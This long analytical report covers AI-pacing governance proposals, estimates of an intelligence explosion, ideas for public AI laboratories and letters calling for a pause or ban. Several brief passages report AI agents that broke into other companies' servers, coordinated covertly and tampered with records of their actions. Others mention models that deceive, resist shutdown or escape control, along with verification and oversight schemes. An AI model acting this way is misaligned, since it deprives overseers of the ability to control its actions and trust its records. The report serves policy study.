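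In an open letter of April 2023, the Association for Mathematical Consciousness Science asked the technology industry, the scientific community and society as a whole to include consciousness research in responsible AI development. The signatories argued that AI systems with feelings, or even human-level consciousness, were no longer science fiction, and that people need to understand consciousness to judge the ethical and safety consequences. Later that year, members of the association asked more directly for money in comments to the United Nations.

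Companies are unlikely to fill this gap by themselves. They have little commercial reason to find out whether the AI systems they sell can suffer, since a positive answer would limit what they and their customers may do with them. Scientists don't agree on a theory of consciousness, so a public funder would struggle to tell whether a project has made progress. The question of whether AI can suffer is also largely separate from the question of how to control it, because an AI agent with no experiences can still break into another company's servers.

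### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier* came out on 28 July 2026. The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The letter has six sentences of argument and one request. The signatories begin by saying that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that this is not guaranteed. They say the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. Nobody can predict exactly how much this will speed up progress, they write, but there is "a real risk" that AI will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it.

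Society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. But every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the world has no tools for pacing AI development across the whole frontier. The signatories refer to existing work on monitoring new models and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that deliberate pacing would need. They don't specify an amount of funding, an agency or a particular tool.

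On the first day, 1,134 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, 867 by name and 267 anonymously. A copy of that day's list shows 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total passed 1,200 a day later and kept growing. By early August, Willison counted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, among the signatories.

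*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter. OpenAI said that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic referred to research it had published in June on AI systems that improve themselves. Critics suspect the companies of self-interest.

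On 21 July, a week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. According to Axios, its models had also got into the systems of a second company, Modal Labs. Chan and colleagues report that about 1,200 AI agents took part. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

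The breach probably helped the letter find signatories, but it can't be the only reason for the letter, because Anthropic's research on the need for such tools was already a month old. The comment that Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta and a professor at Berkeley, added to her signature is more closely linked to the breach. She mentioned ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit real software flaws, which the OpenAI models had been trying to score well on.

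The signatories disagree about what should happen next. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may urgently need an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he would rather have a plan than panic. They could all sign because the letter is only about having the option.

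Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised the letter for the same vagueness. He called it "decent by the standards of 2024" but thought it made an extinction risk sound like a problem for ordinary security measures. The letter does describe the danger mildly, but this barely weakens its request for research, since a government would need the same tools whether it feared extinction or a wave of cyberattacks.

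The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, examined the argument in August. It found good evidence that AI research is moving rapidly towards full automation, but much less evidence of how much this would speed up AI progress or what harm it might do. IFP still recommended some preparation, partly because a political backlash could otherwise lead to badly designed measures such as broad bans on new data centres. It also complained that "pacing" could mean many different policies.

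IFP's researchers gave their own definition in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They would first set thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the most dangerous research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. This is more concrete than the letter, but it again raises the problem of distinguishing safety research from capability research.

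### What the tools would consist of

Anyone who wants to slow down AI development has to be able to see it. Computing power is the easiest part to see, because advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips, which a few companies make and which use a lot of electricity. Gan cites a 2023 proposal by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit for checking rules on large training runs. It would work roughly like this:

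1. Governments keep track of who buys advanced chips, so that nobody can secretly collect enough for a large training run.
2. The chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are working on. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the model but changes if the model does.
3. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data and the settings.
4. An inspector picks a few short stretches of the run, repeats them from the record and checks that the results match the fingerprints.

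If they don't match, or if chips were busy at a time with no record, the developer needs to explain why. The inspector repeats only a small part of the run, so a check takes far less computing than the training did.

Engineers still have to build much of the verification technology and find out how easily a determined cheat could defeat it. A 2025 study by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, which Chan and colleagues recommend to policymakers, describes six layers of verification. They include security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. With several layers, an inspector can still catch a developer who has found a way around one of them. The letter's signatories want the US government to support this sort of research, which neither the companies nor most academics have much reason to fund.

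Automated AI research is harder to monitor than a training run. Cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one, but using an AI agent for research mostly means running a finished model. From outside, it looks like an agent writing software for a bank. An inspector would have to know something about the content of the work, which is what the company most wants to keep secret.

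A fixed limit on computing power would also weaken over time. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that better software alone halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability about every four and a half months. At that rate, after 18 months a company within the limit could train a model that would once have needed 16 times as much computing power. Regulators would have to lower the limit regularly or base it on what models can do.

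Pacing would also require a way to intervene. Chan and colleagues propose stricter oversight of data centres that do automated AI research, with procedures for pausing particular jobs without switching off everything else. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, GovAI's summary of their paper, lists a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities as one option.

The biggest obstacle to an international effort may be political. China has called pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the letter, thinks the United States and China would be enough to start with, but relying on only those two countries makes China's suspicion a bigger problem. Verification tools could help by letting each side check whether the other is keeping its promises.

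### The Cambridge paper on an intelligence explosion

On 28 September 2026, two months after the letter, Chan and colleagues set out the evidence on how fast automated AI research could progress. The paper deals mainly with software, because a company can use a better AI system in its research almost immediately, while new chip factories take years to build.

Chan and colleagues base their estimate of an AI workforce in the millions on two figures. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and in one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers. Because both the token use and the comparison with human work are uncertain, they give a range of 2 million to 200 million. They also assume that expert-level systems will cost no more to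 run than today's.

A large workforce isn't enough, though, because discoveries get harder to make as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists use a number, *r*, to describe the balance between research effort and this growing difficulty. Progress fades if *r* is below 1, continues at the same rate if it is exactly 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates for three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9.

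They use the averages of these estimates to calculate how quickly AI progress could accelerate once AI does all AI research. Software quality now doubles about every four and a half months. In their model, each doubling makes progress about 31% faster, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of advances at today's pace takes about five weeks.

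The result is very sensitive to *r*, which is the returns to research labour (1.40) divided by the rate at which ideas get harder to find (1.01). The growth rate depends on the difference between these two quantities. If the difference were 0.1 instead of 0.39, the same calculation would give about five years instead of a year and a half. Software would also have to become ten billion times better, rather than a few hundred times, and it might well reach physical limits first. For two of the three research areas, the 90% range for *r* includes values below 1, which would mean no explosion.

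Chan and colleagues acknowledge these problems. The estimates come from years in which computing power grew very fast, so they may overstate how much progress came from software rather than more chips. If experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the available data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion. Long training runs and tasks that AI can't do could also slow progress. Olson's news report, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (2026), has a section on these doubts.

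Their mid-2028 date for months-long research projects also assumes that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete will keep doubling about every three months, as it has since 2024. Experts at a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) disagreed about how likely rapid automation was, and CSET reports that some people see AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. That view has become harder to hold now that AI does so much of Anthropic's research, but it doesn't follow that progress will speed up tenfold.

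The evidence is good enough to justify preparing, though not slowing down now, and Chan and colleagues ask governments to prepare. Above all, they want governments to find out what is happening inside AI companies. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving, how they divide spending between people and computing, and what has gone wrong. Governments would also pay independent organisations to measure these things. Such reports are needed because, according to Olson, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models did something that outside evaluators would consider problematic.

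The next request is for ways to steer or restrain an intelligence explosion. Governments could require adequate safety measures before a company expands its automated research, or have it test the most capable research systems on isolated networks. They would pay for research into verification and negotiate agreements with other countries. If companies neglect safety research or treatments for rare diseases, governments could support them with tax incentives, computing power, prizes and advance market commitments.

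A week earlier, Clark (2026) summarised a paper with a similar list, by the US research organisation RAND, in *Import AI 473*. RAND's researchers want the United States to fund AI safety, visibility into computing power, verification technology and regulatory expertise now, so that it still has a choice later. Keeping that choice is the best argument for funding tools that a government may never use. Training inspectors and developing monitoring devices takes years, and an intelligence explosion might not leave that much time.

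Finally, Chan and colleagues recommend preparing society for the effects, with emergency plans for mass unemployment or an AI system that escapes control, and money for medical defences against biological weapons designed with AI. They also recommend safeguards against governments themselves. A state that can pause AI research could use this power to hold back every company except one it favours. A government that no longer needs many people to run it would also be easier for a small group to take over.

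## Calls for a publicly run AI laboratory

Even with generous grants, academics would mostly study models that companies had built. Some researchers and officials therefore want governments to build advanced AI themselves, or at least to direct the work. They propose three designs. An open facility would resemble CERN, where scientists from many countries share equipment and publish their results. A closed international laboratory would have sole permission to build the most advanced systems. A national crash programme would be modelled on the Manhattan Project, in which the United States secretly developed the first atomic bombs.

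### An open facility like CERN

Chatham House, a British think tank, says some people want an institution like CERN for AI safety partly because CERN has succeeded in pooling its members' money and experts. In 2018, years before ChatGPT, a network of European laboratories called CLAIRE proposed a shared European facility for AI modelled on CERN.

LAION, a German non-profit known for the image dataset behind the picture generator Stable Diffusion, launched a petition for a publicly run AI laboratory on 29 March 2023, a week after FLI's pause letter. Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023) treated the petition as an alternative to that letter. *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) called a slowdown "understandable but untenable". It argued that companies and states would carry on in secret while public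 researchers lost the chance to examine advanced systems.

One open letter called on the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and any other willing country to fund a supercomputing centre with at least 100,000 AI chips. It gave no cost estimate, but leading chips sold for about $30,000 each in 2023, so 100,000 of them would have cost about $3 billion. Under the proposal, researchers would run the centre, and elected institutions in the member countries would oversee it. The staff would train models comparable to GPT-4 and release them with their training data, so that anyone could study what the models had learned from. Small companies and public agencies could adapt the models without handing their own data to a large corporation.

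Risky experiments would take place in safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those for dangerous viruses. But Schuhmann and colleagues also wanted the results to be public, and expected this to help people find risks sooner. That is plausible for many faults, but nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, and they didn't say who would decide that a model was too dangerous to release.

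The petition had 3,627 signatures when it closed in June 2023, about a tenth as many as the pause letter has now. According to openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), the organisers never delivered it to the governments it addressed. LAION made a smaller request in *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe*, an open letter to the European Parliament. Its signatories wanted public supercomputers on which European researchers could study open models under controlled conditions.

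The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, has since developed a more European, less open version. CFG's *CERN for AI* argues that nobody yet knows how to make frontier AI safe and reliable, and that the EU can't depend on foreign, profit-driven companies to find out. It also argues that a public laboratory could quickly overtake these companies in safety research, because they invest so much more in making AI capable than in making it safe. Member countries and companies would get access to data and research and, as shareholders, would receive dividends from the models the laboratory sold.

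The dividends might attract members, but they would also give the laboratory a reason to release a profitable model before its safety researchers had finished their work on it. CERN has never had this problem because there is no market for discoveries such as the Higgs boson. Its experience is also a poor guide to writing technical standards and benchmarks. Chatham House points out that a safety institution might need to do this work, whereas CERN has concentrated on fundamental science.

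### A single laboratory with a monopoly

A CERN for AI would add one more developer to those already competing. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) instead proposed replacing the competition with a single institution, in the research paper *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. They didn't collect signatures for the proposal. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of what people can do, although they note that definitions vary and that some people use the term to mean superintelligence.

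Countries would join by treaty, perhaps starting with the United States, China and a few others. Each member would forbid anyone except MAGIC from training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. Cloud companies already record how much computing their customers use, so governments could order them to refuse jobs above the limit. Later the members would keep a directory of advanced chips. They would stop selling chips and chip-making equipment to countries that did not join or broke the rules.

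The laboratory's scientists would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs whose limits they could prove. They would build something stronger only after succeeding, and would otherwise wait for a breakthrough. The computers would have no connection to the internet, the scientists would work in separate groups under close monitoring, and anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison. Singapore is one suggested site because it has good relations with both the United States and China.

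All members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as new medicines, which cost almost nothing to pass on, but not all members would have access to the laboratory itself. Hausenloy and colleagues want as many countries as possible to observe the ban, but only a small, carefully selected group of researchers to do the most advanced work.

*Taking control*, another 2023 paper in favour of MAGIC, gives the main safety argument. It proposes pairing the laboratory with a worldwide cap on computing power, so that scientists there could study how to control powerful AI for as long as they needed without worrying that a competitor would build it first.

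Hausenloy and colleagues recognise that the members would have to keep lowering the cap on computing as software improved. At the rate of improvement that Chan and colleagues cite, a training run at the proposed limit could now produce a model that would have needed about 300 times as much computing in October 2023. However, a ban on large experiments would probably have slowed this progress.

They also acknowledge that one laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many independent teams, and suggest a network of fewer than ten as a compromise. Even successful safety research could be risky to share. If MAGIC's scientists found a way to get the same ability from a much smaller model, outsiders could use the method to make a large model far more powerful.

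Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether countries would agree to the ban. Their evidence that a big project can keep secrets is also weak. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak. That project hid its work more successfully from the public than from the Soviet Union, whose spies on the staff passed details of the bomb to Moscow.

### A national crash programme

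In its *2024 Report to Congress*, published that November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. The commission listed this first among the ten recommendations it considered most important, out of 32. Its 12 members, from both parties, approved the report unanimously. They defined AGI in terms close to superintelligence, as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

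Under the programme, the government would get money and authority to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in US defence purchasing, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. So despite the comparison with the Manhattan Project, private companies would apparently do most of the work. The recommendation includes no budget, safety requirements or rules on who may use the finished system.

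The proposal was in line with political opinion in Washington. Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners the following February and reported broad support in both parties for outcompeting China and little intention of regulating the AI industry.

It is less clear what the government's money would add. In 1942, nobody was going to build an atomic bomb unless a government paid for it. The Manhattan Project took up about 0.4% of US economic output, or roughly $120 billion a year at today's output. By one estimate, the largest cloud companies were already going to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, most of it for AI.

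### Sabotage and escalation

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make the best-known objection to a national project. They ask what China would do if the United States gathered its best researchers and chips in a desert compound to build superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI.

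China would know about the project, because satellites can easily detect a site of that size. If the Americans succeeded, they might gain permanent military dominance. If they built a superintelligence and lost control of it, people in China could die along with everyone else. Chinese leaders would have reason to stop the project in either case, and they would have to act before it was finished.

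Rival states could start by spying on the staff. Next they might bribe or blackmail someone to tamper with the training data, or have hackers subtly disrupt the training so that the model performed worse than expected. If that failed, they could openly attack the cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a buried data centre would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers. It would also take three to five times as long to build, and total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars.

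The Center for AI Safety's paper *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage, and expects the threat of sabotage to deter any country from making a bid for dominance. It calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The paper recommends that governments keep the stand-off stable by making clear which actions would provoke which responses, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections. The center's sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, urges policymakers to adopt the plan in its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper*.

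Hendrycks and colleagues are convincing about China's motives, but less so about how stable the stand-off would be. A nuclear attack is easy to recognise, but a government watching a foreign AI project would have to guess when it had become too dangerous, and automated AI research can look much like ordinary commercial use. The government might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Foreign rivals would also have almost the same reasons to attack a private company close to superintelligence as a government project.

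### Security and control inside a national project

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, make this last point in defence of a national project. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), they spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including intelligence officers, AI researchers and data centre designers. They also toured a data centre with former special forces soldiers.

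One of the soldiers estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The head of security thought it would take at least six months to get the roughly $2 billion site running again. Simple, cheap additions could block the cheapest version of the attack.

Other weaknesses are harder to fix. A single Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server and keep working when it is off. Most transformer substations contain Chinese parts, which a saboteur could exploit. Harris and Harris believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. A researcher told them that staff at one company jokingly called their employer "the leading Chinese AI lab". Many of the sources are anonymous, and the brothers blacked out the details of the attacks, so outsiders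 can't check how realistic the attacks are.

Hiring would be another problem. Many of the best AI researchers in the United States are Chinese nationals, and Harris and Harris warn that the Chinese government puts pressure on people with family or money in China. If the project excluded these researchers, it would lose much of the talent it needed.

Harris and Harris favour putting the Department of Energy in charge, as it has experience with supercomputers and nuclear security. But most of the specialists they asked, including some in government, doubted that officials could manage such fast-moving research day to day. Companies would therefore do much of the work. Private investors would keep funding work to make AI more capable and would profit from any models that were safe to sell, while the government would pay for security, oversight and research into controlling AI.

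Harris and Harris point out that a political appointee running such a laboratory for a four-year term could end up more powerful than any leader in history. They borrow some safeguards from the command of nuclear weapons, such as requiring several people to approve a major decision independently. Under their proposal, overseers would talk directly to the scientists instead of relying on managers' reports, and could halt the work if security failed or the AI looked too hard to control. These safeguards would have to be in place before the AI became powerful, because its controllers might later be able to ignore any new rules.

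Harris and Harris respond to the sabotage objection by saying that the danger already exists. American companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, and China can attack them or steal from them more easily than it could with a guarded government site. Better security should therefore come first, whether or not there is a national project, because without it China would also benefit from any faster progress.

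This is a good argument for protecting data centres. It is weaker for the project as a whole, because Harris and Harris also want the United States to actively delay China's progress towards superintelligence. If the Chinese government knew this, it would have much more reason to retaliate. Harris and Harris see no prospect of cooperation for now, and report that no national security professional they had spoken to took the idea seriously. But they do want the project to develop chips that could enforce an agreement without either side having to trust the other. The project would therefore have a use for the same research that *Pacing the Frontier* requested.

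### How the designs compare

MAGIC has the strictest safety rule, since its scientists would have to stop whenever they couldn't show that a model was safe. The rule would achieve little if a major country refused to join, because that country could carry on alone and might see MAGIC as a hostile attempt at dominance. A CERN for AI would not slow the companies down, but it would let independent scientists study advanced models from the inside and could begin without a treaty. A national crash programme is the hardest to defend on safety grounds. Harris and Harris argue that a long lead over China would give American researchers time to learn how to control superintelligence. That is true only if the researchers are willing to use the lead to slow down, and they can't be sure how far behind China is.

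An open facility spreads power most widely. MAGIC would spread control among many governments but put all the most advanced AI in one place, so no rival system could resist a small group that took it over. In a national project, the officials of a single country would pose the same danger, and even fewer outsiders could object.

China would gain little by sabotaging an open laboratory, since it could download the results. As a member of MAGIC, it would also have a stake in the work, though its spies would have easier access. But a fully open laboratory would also help criminals and terrorists if its models became dangerous enough. For now, the most practical choice is probably a CERN-like facility that publishes its safety research and keeps its most capable models secure. MAGIC would make sense only once governments could verify a worldwide ban.

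*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One difference between AI and the bomb is a particular problem for a secret project. The United States could get what it wanted from its bombs while keeping them in storage, but most of the economic value of AI comes from letting large numbers of people use it.

### What governments have built by late 2026

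No government has set up anything like MAGIC. The United States uses the language of a crash programme but has not started one. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, an official website, says the country is in a race for superintelligence and intends to win. The flagship project on the site is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 and which involves 15 federal agencies. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that the agencies had committed over $5 billion to it.

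US officials have compared the urgency of the Genesis Mission to that of the Manhattan Project, according to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), a Chinese news report. But the mission is closer to a large grant programme than to a secret laboratory, and its purpose is to use AI to speed up research on subjects such as nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing. The Department of Energy chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits 4.

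The EU began with computing power. In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, compared its planned AI "gigafactories", large computing centres for training AI, to a CERN for AI. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reported the call for proposals in July 2026. The gigafactories could supply a public laboratory with computing power, but they don't come with a scientific staff or a research programme.

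On 2 December 2026, seven European countries launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris with the European Commission's support. The non-profit laboratory will combine public computing time with €800 million in private pledges over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

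EFAI is the closest any group of governments has come to the CERN model, though it is much smaller than LAION wanted. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a summary written by AI agents, gives its computing power as 100 million chip-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night. That is roughly a ninth of the number in the 2023 petition. Safety also doesn't seem to be its main purpose. In *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the French presidency (Élysée) presents the laboratory as a way to advance "sovereign" European AI research, and Le Fil IA says its research is on new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world.

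## Calls to halt development until it is shown to be safe

Nearly all supporters of a public laboratory expect somebody to build more advanced AI, though they disagree about who should. FLI's 2015 letter recommended safety research alongside development, without making either depend on the other. Two of its later letters call on developers to wait. The pause letter of March 2023 asked companies to stop for six months and agree on safety rules. The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until safety research has succeeded.

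### The pause letter

FLI dated the letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. A week later, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and by 5 May there were 27,565. FLI's staff wrote the text in consultation with Bengio, Russell and others, according to FLI's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023).

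The signatories wanted every leading company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way outsiders could verify. If the companies couldn't arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the companies and independent experts would write shared safety protocols to make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Companies could still sell their existing models and make them more accurate.

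The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) 2023 letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments", listed public funding for safety research among the measures to pursue in parallel with a pause, alongside new regulators and liability for harm. The pause didn't depend on any of these measures, and the letter set no test for when it could end. But the letter also said that powerful AI systems should be developed "only once we are confident that their effects ...". FLI's 2025 "Statement on Superintelligence" made a similar principle a condition for lifting its proposed ban on developing superintelligence.

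The threshold would have been hard to apply. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) suggested measuring a model's power by the computing used to train it, but OpenAI had kept GPT-4's figure secret, so its competitors couldn't have known exactly when they were exceeding it. FLI also conceded that the new regulators and audits would take longer than six months to set up. It mainly hoped that the competing companies would use the pause to coordinate, and argued that the pause was too short for other countries to catch up.

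FLI cited the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering as a precedent. Biologists had voluntarily stopped some of their experiments before the conference. Most of them were academics and lost little but time, whereas an AI company that stopped could lose its customers.

No leading company announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't start for some time, but the company kept extending GPT-4. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. In July Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2, though neither was clearly above the letter's threshold. Musk, who had called for the pause, announced his own AI company, xAI, the same month. No government imposed a moratorium. The closest thing to shared safety protocols was the voluntary promises that seven companies made to the White House in July, including one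 to have outside experts test their models before release.

Some signatories never expected the companies to stop, and AI ethics researchers thought the letter distracted people from harm AI was already doing. Mowshowitz, who didn't sign it, was at first glad it existed. He later called this a mistake in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, because opponents had used the letter for years to mock anyone worried about advanced AI as wanting an immediate pause.

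### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) next letter was shorter and concerned systems that didn't exist yet. The 2025 "Statement on Superintelligence" calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that should not be lifted before there is "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that development "will be done safely and controllably". FLI added only a short preamble, which defines superintelligence and lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence to human extinction.

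The statement calls for a ban on building superintelligence until safety research has succeeded, but it doesn't mention funding for that research. Companies could keep improving ordinary AI systems. Mowshowitz, who signed, takes the statement to cover any action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. He noted that its loudest critics didn't expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecasts a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI companies for now.

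The first signatories were a more mixed group than in 2023. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bengio, Hinton and five Nobel laureates, but also Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti and Prince Harry. The number of signatories rose from over 15,000 on the first day to 32,214 when Mowshowitz wrote about it, and the Center for AI Safety soon reported over 50,000. It has since passed 134,000.

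### The poll

FLI published a poll alongside the statement. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read descriptions of "expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled professionals, and "superhuman AI", which would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The pollsters also told them that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, and that supporters expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks.

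| View on how people should develop it | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only once it is shown to be safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Classed by the pollsters as ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) adds the first two rows together to report that 64% oppose superhuman AI, at least until it is proven safe. Only about a third of respondents chose the statement's own position, a ban that ends when the technology is safe, and nearly as many wanted a permanent ban.

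Tegmark went further and said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He got this number by counting everyone except the 5% who wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible. His 95% therefore includes the roughly 11% who were content with normal business processes, which is arguably how companies develop AI now.

The pollsters also found that 72% of people who scored high on a test of their knowledge of what AI can already do wanted to wait or never build superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those who scored low. The test probably accounts for part of this difference, because it counted as correct the answers that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. Respondents who believed this scored higher and also had more reason to be worried.

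FLI hasn't defined "strong public buy-in", and the poll suggests it might be hard to get. If 30% of people remain opposed in principle, almost everyone else would have to agree. The poll also covers only one country, but a superintelligence built there could affect everyone.

### Ball's objection and Alexander's reply

Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and later joined OpenAI, called the statement counterproductive and silly. He mainly objected that the signatories hadn't said how a ban would work, and argued that any real version "would not feel nice to sign". He thought that without global coordination, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible. But he thought a worldwide ban would also be bad, because it would need a global organisation with almost no limits on its power.

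The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can agree on a goal first, and that experts can come up with specific plans once everyone knows that many others share it. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the exchange, Alexander also doubted that a ban had to take the form Ball imagined, and asked why even that form would be worse than doing nothing.

Ball conceded that Alexander's comparison with the abolition of slavery made some sense. He wrote that he would have kept quiet if the signatories had said only that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to waiting until someone proves it safe, because he didn't understand how existing research could continue under such a rule. The objection surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed. He had assumed that FLI included the condition as a compromise to appeal to people like Ball.

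Alexander is right that a movement can start with a goal, and abolitionists never had to say what evidence would make slavery acceptable. But the signatories also said what would end the ban, so it's fair to ask how anyone could meet their condition.

Ball and Tegmark later debated the statement on a podcast, Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball said that a law against superintelligence would have to define it, and that the definition would probably cover useful systems too. His example was an AI that had solved the open problems in mathematics, wrote better code than any person and sped up AI research. He expected such a system by about 2030 and thought it might well be harmless. Today's AI systems already do some of this, so legislators would need to settle the definition soon.

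Tegmark said the vagueness was deliberate. He argued that the public agreed child pornography should be illegal before lawyers settled on an exact definition. He also thought a law didn't need to define superintelligence. Under his proposal, companies would have to persuade independent experts that a powerful system wouldn't cause certain harms, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the government. Ball replied that this was a licensing system rather than a ban.

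Stuart Russell had understood the statement much as Tegmark did. In a comment that Hardin quotes, he said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that might cause human extinction. Companies have to show that a nuclear reactor's design is safe before they start building it, and most people wouldn't call that a ban on reactors.

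Russell's reading fits the demand for scientific consensus fairly well, but not the demand for public buy-in, since a regulator can license a reactor that most people dislike. The requirement would also be a ban in practice at first, because no company can meet it today.

### What scientists would have to agree on

The signatories disagree about how safe superintelligence would have to be. Bengio wants scientists to work out how to design AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". No medicine or aeroplane meets that standard, and a ban based on it might never end. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe, and would accept a very low risk. Scientists can try to estimate the risk, but they have no special authority to decide how much of it other people should accept, which is a good reason to ask for public consent as well.

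Relevant research includes calculating how often a method of control would fail. Tegmark described a paper he wrote with three MIT graduate students on recursive oversight, in which people supervise a weak AI, which supervises a slightly stronger one, and so on up to a superintelligence. He said that even in their most optimistic scenario, control failed 92% of the time. The result depends on how well a model of oversight applies to machines that nobody has built, but other scientists can check the assumptions and try to design a better method.

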